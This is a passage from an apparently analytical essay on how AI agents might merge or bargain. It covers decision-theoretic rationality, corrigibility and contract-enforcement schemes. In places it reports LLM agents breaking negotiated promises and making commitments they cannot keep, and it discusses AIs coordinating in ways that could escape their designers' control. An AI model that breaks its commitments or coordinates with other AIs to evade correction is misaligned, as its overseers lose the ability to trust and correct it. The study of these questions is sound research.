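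A party's security level can be lower than its fallback. For example, if Alice can destroy the cake, Bob's security level is 0, although he would normally expect 20 without a merger. The technology that holds Bob to a fair bet could therefore also hold him to a bad deal he signed under threat. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists extortion among the dangers of credible commitments.

Reading code is also harder than in the simple model. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), early constructions of this kind were brittle because they required the programs to match exactly. Later work lets programs reason about or simulate each other, but simulation can leave the parties worse off by making new threats possible.

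A further difficulty is that modern AI systems are neural networks, whose goals aren't written as a separate piece of code. The forum essay *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* compares AIs reading each other's code to people trying to coordinate by looking at each other's MRI scans. Dai had answered a similar objection in 2019 by suggesting that AIs might isolate the parts of their networks that encode their goals, then build a successor that optimises a weighted average of the outputs. He expected AIs that couldn't do this to lose out to those that could.

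We think this reply shows that such a merger is conceivable, but not that AIs will be able to carry it out. An agent that follows the shifting-weight rule would also need each party's beliefs, so the AIs would have to isolate those as well. If they could, Bob's lie would no longer work, because Alice could read his prior directly.

Other commenters doubted that AIs would be easier to hold to an agreement than people, because software can copy itself and hide, while a person has only one body. Dai replied to a related worry by saying that very capable AIs would be better at both cheating and detecting it. Another commenter pointed out that we don't know which ability would improve faster.

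### AIs that people can correct or shut down

Dai's 2019 post is mainly about what follows if AIs can coordinate easily, for example by merging. Robin Hanson had argued that people could live safely among far more capable robots if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected human property. Dai replied that AIs that can merge don't need laws to keep that peace, so preserving today's legal institutions for their use would probably be futile.

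Dai also thought that a corrigible AI, which lets people shut it down or change how it works, could hardly merge with one that wasn't corrigible or that answered to people in a different way. Suppose the paperclip AI's designers can rewrite it whenever they like, and the staple AI answers to nobody. If the designers kept control of the merged agent, they could remove staples from its goals after the merger. If they didn't, they would lose control of everything their AI had owned.

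Dai concluded that a safety method meant to keep AIs competitive must also preserve their ability to coordinate with other AIs. We agree that outside control makes a permanent merger harder, but the AIs could still make narrower agreements. For example, the designers could promise not to interfere with certain assets until a fixed date, provided someone could enforce the promise.

### Promises between today's AI agents

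Recent experiments test such narrower agreements between agents built on large language models. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), pairs of identical models played a board game. Each player paid for its moves with coloured chips and often needed colours that only the other player had. The players could promise to pay for each other's later moves, but nothing forced them to keep these promises. On average, they left 32% of the promised payments unpaid, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

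When the players could first negotiate a contract that software then enforced, their joint score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. Contracts written in ordinary language and enforced by another model worked less well. On boards where each player needed the other's help, both reached the goal in 46% of games with such a contract, compared with 61% without a contract and 79% with the software version. The players often cited the contract as a reason to refuse further trades that they needed.

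All six models date from 2025 and played only against copies of themselves, so newer models or pairs of different models may behave differently. Still, the results suggest that an enforceable agreement can help even when the parties are poor at keeping promises. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies a different failure, in which agents promise things they have no means of doing. Checking their intentions wouldn't reveal this problem.

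*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a way to enforce an agreement without inspecting the agent. The agent works inside a program called the Airlock, which holds the assets covered by the contract and controls the agent's only channel to the outside world. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action will keep to the contract. The Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails. Both parties verify which software the Airlock is running before they sign.

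In one example, a family hires a travel agency's agent and places €300 in the Airlock. The agent can collect the money only by proving that it has booked all three nights and obtained a visa. Once it has proved this, the family can't withhold payment. The parties have to trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the information the Airlock receives about the outside world, but they don't have to trust the agent.

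A system like this could hold Alice and Bob's cake and release it according to its colour, so the loser couldn't back out. It could also suit corrigible AIs, because its guarantees don't depend on which agent is inside. The paperclip AI's designers could change or replace it without releasing its assets from the contract.

But the Airlock enforces only the terms the parties wrote down, so it wouldn't detect that Bob had lied about his beliefs during the negotiation. The two AIs would also remain separate and would still have to spend resources on bargaining, which Dai hoped a merger would save. Ciliberto and colleagues have so far developed the system for one agent under one contract, and they haven't tested whether agents can find the required proofs with little enough time and computation for practical use.

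## Judging whether the merged agent is rational

Dick and Jane may have good reasons to build an agent that isn't itself rational, so we have to judge the agent separately from the agreement. The usual way is to check its preferences against the axioms behind expected utility. We can check four designs:

- A fixed-weight agent maximises one weighted sum of the parties' utilities under one prior.
- A coin-first agent is an ordinary maximiser of one party's utility. The parties toss a coin to decide whose, and only then build the agent.
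- A coin-loving agent ranks its options by the product of the parties' expected utilities, so it can strictly prefer a fair toss to either prize.
- A shifting-weight agent judges each party's utility by that party's own beliefs and gives more weight to whoever predicted better.

| | Fixed-weight | Coin-first | Coin-loving | Shifting-weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | Yes, every option has a score | Yes, every option has a score | Yes, every option has a score | Yes, every option has a score |
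| Independence | Yes, a mixture's score is the average of its parts | Yes, once the coin has landed | No, a toss can beat both its prizes | Yes, a mixture's score is the average of its parts |
| State-independent utility | Yes, it has one utility function for all states | Yes, it has the winner's utility function | The test doesn't apply | Generally no, because the weights depend on the state |
| Bayesian updating | Yes | Yes | Its beliefs can follow Bayes' rule, but its choices also depend on past risks | Yes |
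| Consistency over time | Yes | Yes | Only if it keeps to its original plan | Yes |

The fixed-weight agent passes because it is Bayesian by construction. If its prior is an average of the parties' priors, it must take that average only once, because linear pooling isn't externally Bayesian, as *Extending Bayesian Theory to Cooperative Groups* (Seidenfeld, 2012) illustrates. The coin-first agent is also Bayesian by construction, because it is created only after the coin has landed.

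The coin-loving agent fails the independence axiom, so it can't be tested for state-independent utility. In Mongin's version of that axiom, an agent counts as preferring one outcome to another in a given state only if it does so whatever happens in the other states. A coin-loving agent that serves the paperclip and staple AIs has no such preference, because it wants staples on tails if heads leads to paperclips, and paperclips on tails if heads leads to staples.

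### What the shifting-weight agent believes

Let p1 and p2 be the parties' priors, u1 and u2 their utility functions, and w1 and w2 their starting weights. An act leads to some outcome x in each state s. The shifting-weight agent picks the act with the highest total of

w1·p1(s)·u1(x) + w2·p2(s)·u2(x), summed over all states s.

If two acts have the same outcome in some state, that state adds the same amount to both totals and makes no difference to the choice, as the sure-thing principle requires. The total has no separate place for the agent's own beliefs, but we can create one. Take any probability distribution q that is positive wherever p1 or p2 is, and rewrite the total as

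Σ q(s) · U(s, x), where U(s, x) = [w1·p1(s)·u1(x) + w2·p2(s)·u2(x)] / q(s).

This is the formula for expected utility, with q as the agent's beliefs and U as a state-dependent utility function. Whatever q we choose, U changes to offset it, so the agent makes the same decisions.

For Dick and Jane with equal weights, here are two of the possible descriptions:

| | Rain has probability 0.2 | Rain has probability 0.5 |
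|---|---|---|
| Value of the car if it rains | 1 | 0.4 |
| Value of the car if it stays dry | 1 | 1.6 |
| Value of the bicycle if it rains | 0.325 | 0.13 |
| Value of the bicycle if it stays dry | 0.231 | 0.37 |
| Red ticket | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| Blue ticket | 0.079 | 0.079 |

If we use bets to find out how likely the merged agent thinks rain is, the answer depends on the prize. The agent is indifferent between a ticket that wins the car if it rains and a 20% chance of the car, which suggests it puts the chance of rain at 20%. But it is also indifferent between a ticket that wins the bicycle if it rains and a 26% chance of the bicycle, which suggests 26%. Jane is surer of rain and likes bicycles more than Dick does, so her forecast counts for more when the prize is a bicycle.

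We can redescribe an ordinary Bayesian agent in the same way. Ada, who puts the chance of rain at 30%, would make the same choices if she put it at 60% but valued everything half as much in a wet week and 1.75 times as much in a dry one. Mongin notes that the usual way of inferring beliefs from choices is therefore partly question-begging, because it assumes that values don't depend on the state. Still, one description gives Ada the same utilities in all weather, and we can treat its 30% as her belief. No description of Dick and Jane's agent does this, because that agent values a bicycle at 32.5% of a car when it rains and only 23.1% when it stays dry.

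The new formula also helps to explain what went wrong at the safe, because it shows that an averaged prior is harmless if the agent's values can vary with the state. If we choose q = w1·p1 + w2·p2, the agent has the same averaged prior that made Dai's merged agent keep both dollars. Suppose each AI gives the other's guess the remaining 10%, so that the average is 0.5 for each guess. In the state where the first guess is right, the first AI's utility gets a weight of 0.9, so the contents are worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and trying the guess is worth 0.5 × 2.7 = 1.35. The first AI's dollar is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 in that state and 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 in the other. Its average value is 1, which is less than 1.35, so the agent tries the guess.

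Under every description, the plan that was best before the agent got new evidence is still best afterwards. When the agent learns that some states are impossible, it drops them from the total. Bayes' rule then multiplies q by the same factor in all the remaining states, which doesn't affect the ranking. We can say either that the weights shift as evidence comes in, or that the agent's values were fixed from the start and always depended on the state.

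### Whether a rational agent needs beliefs of its own

Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish acknowledged in a footnote to their 1989 paper that state-dependent utilities allow a continuum of compromises between Dick and Jane. Any weighted sum of Dick's and Jane's expected utilities, with both weights positive, gives an agent that keeps all the preferences they share, even under the strong Pareto condition. Mongin proves the converse, that any agent that respects unanimity and satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms must use such a sum.

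Economists had already criticised state-independence as an axiom for individuals, apart from any question of merging them. Money, for example, may be worth less to you in states where you die. But Mongin thinks that dropping the axiom completely is too easy a solution. We are supposed to be able to tell a Bayesian's probabilities apart from its values, and without some way to tell them apart, he writes, "Bayesianism vanishes at the same time as the paradox".

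He therefore tests a middle position, using a method that the economists Karni, Schmeidler and Vind proposed in 1983. We ask an agent how it would choose if it had some given beliefs, such as a 50% chance of rain. Since we know those probabilities, we can infer from its answers how much it values each prize in each state. We can then infer its actual probabilities from its actual choices.

This method brings back the impossibility for Dick and Jane if their agent must also respect unanimity in the hypothetical choices. In those choices Dick and Jane use the same probabilities, so the agent must use a weighted sum with the same weights in all weather. The bicycle is then worth the same fraction of a car whether or not it rains. But to respect Dick and Jane's actual preferences, the agent must value the bicycle more when it rains. It can satisfy both requirements only by giving all the weight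 to Dick or all the weight to Jane.

The impossibility is weaker if the parties' own values also depend on the state. Mongin imagines two people on holiday. In good weather, one cares only whether they go rock climbing or canoeing, and the other cares only whether they picnic or swim. In bad weather, neither cares which of the four they do. The theorem then requires the group to copy one person's beliefs only about the relative likelihood of different kinds of good weather. For two agents, *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* reaches a similarly restrictive result.

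Mongin admits that an agent might find it meaningless to ask what it would prefer if it had someone else's beliefs. We think there is another reason not to require unanimity about hypothetical choices in a merger. Jane agrees to the merger because of what she expects from the merged agent, given her actual beliefs. She loses nothing if the merged agent would go against her preferences in a case where she believed something else.

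We also think the shifting-weight agent still has beliefs. Its rule contains two priors, and anyone who knows the rule can see what Dick and Jane each believed and whether either made a mistake. But the agent has no single probability for rain, so if an outsider wanted a forecast from it, Dick and Jane would have to agree separately on how to produce one.

### Whether a stranger can exploit the agent

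The money pump argument for transitivity has counterparts for the other axioms. A Dutch book is a series of bets that leaves an agent who accepts it worse off whatever happens.

Neither the fixed-weight agent nor the shifting-weight agent can suffer such a loss. Each accepts a trade only if it doesn't lower the agent's total over the states that are still possible, and the trade can't affect states the agent has already ruled out. So no series of trades can lower the total over all the original states, as it would if it left both parties poorer in every state. This holds if both parties have positive weights, both want money, and each state is possible according to at least one of them. The agent doesn't need to foresee later trades.

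The shifting-weight agent may still look vulnerable, since it bets on rain as if the chance were 20% when the prize is a car and 26% when it is a bicycle. Suppose it holds a ticket for the bicycle if it rains, and a stranger tries to profit from the difference through four swaps:

1. The agent gives up the ticket for a 26% chance of the bicycle.
2. Since the bicycle is currently worth a 25% chance of the car, it exchanges this for a 6.5% chance of the car.
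3. It exchanges that for a ticket that gives a 32.5% chance of the car if it rains.
4. If it rains, it exchanges the 32.5% chance of the car for the bicycle.

The agent is back where it started. It was indifferent at every step, so the stranger could never charge a fee. The two betting rates are compatible because the exchange rate between bicycles and cars changes with the weather.

An agent that reset its weights after every observation could be led into a sure loss. Suppose Dick and Jane's agent returns to equal weights whenever it learns something, and holds a ticket that gives a 30% chance of the car if it rains. That ticket is worth 0.06 to the agent, and a ticket for the bicycle if it rains is worth 0.065, so it pays a small fee to swap. If it then rains, equal weights make the bicycle worth only 0.25, and the agent pays another fee to get back its 30% chance of the car. It loses one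 fee if the weather is dry and two if it rains. An agent with shifted weights would value the bicycle at 0.325 after rain and keep it.

The coin-loving agent can lose money in the same way. Garrabrant's married couple might start with a plan to choose Boston if Bob's job offer falls through. Before learning whether it does, they would pay a penny to replace Boston with Atlanta, because this raises the product of their expected utilities from 0.192 to 0.235. If the offer then falls through, a stranger could charge them another penny to switch back to Boston. They would end up with their original plan and two pennies poorer.

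The two trades guarantee a loss only if the couple judge each choice afresh and don't foresee the second trade. If they foresee it, they will turn down the first trade and keep their money, but they will be stuck with a plan they like less. If they can commit to Atlanta, they will accept the first trade and refuse the second. So a coin-loving agent can avoid a sure loss only with foresight or commitment, which the shifting-weight agent doesn't need.

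We shouldn't rely too much on these tests. According to *Complete Class*, money pump and Dutch book arguments use hypothetical games to justify constraints on real decisions. A money pump also works only if the agent doesn't notice it, and being willing to bet isn't the same as having a belief. The essay favors arguments that show an irrational agent a better option over arguments that exploit it. The ruler argument from the section on shared beliefs is of the first kind, because it shows that without suitable weights, some other policy would be better for one party and no worse for the other. Dick and Jane have a reason to care about this even if nobody ever tries to exploit them.

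### Whether groups must rank every option

Another way to widen the standard is to drop the ordering axiom and let a group leave some options unranked. According to the 1989 paper, Savage required this axiom of individuals but not of groups. On that view, a merged agent is not irrational just because it leaves some options unranked.

Levi (1982), in *Conflict and Social Agency*, argues that groups should be held to the same standard of rationality as individuals. Economists already treat families as consumers with preferences, and firms as decision makers. For Levi, a person, an animal, an automaton or a committee is an agent if it has choices, beliefs and values and we can sensibly criticise it for being irrational. A group's choice is still real even if we can redescribe it as a set of choices by its members, just as a person's choice is still real even if we can redescribe it as events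 in the brain.

The economist J. M. Buchanan argued that it is inconsistent to judge a group's rationality by its members' values. He thought that a group must have values of its own if it is really an agent. Levi replies that groups, like people, can act for the benefit of others. The same reply answers the doubt that a merged agent can be a real agent when all its goals come from Dick and Jane.

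Levi thinks that we should relax the ordering requirement for everybody. He returns to Allais's puzzle, in a version with larger prizes:

| Choice | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First | $1 million for certain | $5 million with chance 10%, $1 million with chance 89%, otherwise nothing |
| Second | $1 million with chance 11%, otherwise nothing | $5 million with chance 10%, otherwise nothing |

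A Bayesian takes the safer option in both cases if the step from nothing to $1 million is worth more than ten times as much as the step from $1 million to $5 million, and the riskier option in both if it is worth less than that. Levi sees no reason why a rational person must have settled how the two steps compare. Someone who hasn't can compare the worst results instead, which favours the safer option in the first choice. In the second choice the worst results are the same, so the person compares the second worst, which favours the riskier option. Many people choose this way. On Levi's account the choices don't violate the sure-thing principle, because the person picked an option without preferring it overall.

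The same idea applies to the paperclip and staple AIs, which haven't settled as a group how much each goal should count. Paperclips, staples and a fair toss each have the highest expected utility, or tie for it, under some weights, so expected utility alone doesn't rule any of them out. If the group then compares how the worse-off AI would do under each option, it will choose the toss, which gives that AI 0.45 instead of 0. This choice doesn't violate independence, because the group never preferred the toss to the other two options all things considered.

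Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish also suggested giving up completeness. They represent incomplete preferences by a set of pairs, each with a probability distribution and a utility function. The agent prefers one option to another only if every pair favours it. For Dick and Jane, the set contains Dick's pair (P = 0.1, U = 0.1) and Jane's pair (P = 0.3, U = 0.4). Both pairs favour the red ticket, so the agent prefers it to the blue one. But the agent has no preference between the bicycle and a 20% chance of the car, because Dick prefers the chance of the car and Jane prefers the bicycle.

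The set can't include the midpoint between Dick and Jane. The midpoint agent prefers the blue ticket, so adding its pair would remove Dick and Jane's shared preference for the red ticket. By the 1989 theorem, adding any pair other than Dick's or Jane's would remove some shared preference.

Such an agent keeps every shared preference and satisfies independence, but it still needs a way to choose when the pairs rank the options differently. Suppose Ada and Ben's manager has incomplete preferences and has to say yes or no to two proposals. The first would give Ada 1 util and take 3 from Ben, and the second would give Ben 1 util and take 3 from Ada. Ada and Ben disagree about both, so the manager has no preference between yes and no on either one. If it says yes to both, Ada and Ben each lose 2 utils. A manager with fixed weights would never do this, because it would say yes to the first only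 if Ada's weight were more than three times Ben's, and to the second only if Ben's were more than three times Ada's.

The manager with incomplete preferences could avoid the mistake by considering both decisions together or by remembering what it had already given up. Still, the example shows why parties to a merger would want a complete ranking. Levi argues against a complete ranking on the grounds that a society often has no good reason to weigh its citizens' interests in any particular way. But two parties who bargain over the weights have a reason to use the ones they agreed on.

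### How far to widen the standard

The two examples that led Dai to call for an expanded definition of rationality challenge different axioms. The paperclip example challenges independence, since the merged agent has to prefer a coin toss to either goal. The safe example challenges state-independent utility, since an agent that follows the shifting-weight rule there satisfies independence. The AIs can handle the paperclip example by tossing the coin before the merger, so only the safe example seems to us to require an expanded definition.

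Mongin prefers to keep the standard and override some unanimous preferences, though he calls this preference highly qualified. The insurer in his example is a person, like the experts, so he finds it natural to expect the same rationality from all of them. The insurer can estimate the experts' probabilities and utilities separately and then combine each. He defends this by arguing that we should respect people's values but check their factual beliefs against the evidence.

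Mongin also sees a weakness in this argument, because judgments of value depend on facts too. People consider a hole in the ozone layer bad because of what they know about its effects, and a fortune is worth less to someone who knows he will die tomorrow. If even an individual's values depend on beliefs, it seems less damaging that a merged agent's beliefs and values don't separate cleanly.

Another response is that the merged agent does maximise expected utility, but we described its situation too coarsely. If we include a hidden coin that represents which party is right, the shifting-weight agent becomes an ordinary planner that is unsure how the coin landed. Similarly, *Complete Class* treats coin tosses as part of the state of the world, so a utility function can favour paperclips on heads and staples on tails. Or we could apply the standard only to whole policies, and ask whether some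 utility function makes the agent's policy optimal.

But this makes the standard too easy to meet. For any policy, we can assign utility 1 to every history in which the agent follows it and 0 to every other history. The policy then maximises expected utility. Even the couple who paid two pennies to end up with their original plan would count as rational, because we could say they valued making exactly those trades.

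For a merged agent, we favour an intermediate standard that keeps ordering, independence, Bayesian updating and consistency over time, and drops only state-independent utility. This standard still excludes the coin-loving agent and the agent that resets its weights, but it allows Dick and Jane to build an efficient agent. They can limit how the agent's values depend on the state by requiring its rule to contain only their own priors and utility functions and the starting weights. The agent then can't justify a strange decision by appealing to a strange utility function that neither of them has.

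In a later forum discussion, Dai considered agents that depart further from the standard. These agents follow his updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a whole policy by considering what would happen in each world it might be in, and doesn't update on what it observes. Dai pointed out that such an agent need not have beliefs separate from its values. His example has three boxes. Two are free, one with an apple and the other with an orange. The third costs a penny and contains an apple or an orange, depending on a coin toss.

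An expected utility maximiser that cares only about fruit and money will never pay for the third box. An updateless agent might, because it can prefer getting an apple in one possible world and an orange in the other to getting the same fruit in both. Dai concluded that we can't say how likely an agent with that preference thinks each world is. Some readers doubted that a rational agent would pay, since it could toss its own penny to choose between the free boxes.

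Dai's example doesn't by itself violate independence, because an agent whose utility depends on the state could value apples more in one world and oranges more in the other, just as Dick and Jane's agent values bicycles more in the rain. We can test this by swapping the fruit between the two worlds. The state-dependent agent would no longer want the third box, because each world would now contain the fruit it values less there. An agent that was still just as willing to pay for the box would want variety across worlds for its own sake, and no assignment of values to fruit in each world could explain its choices.
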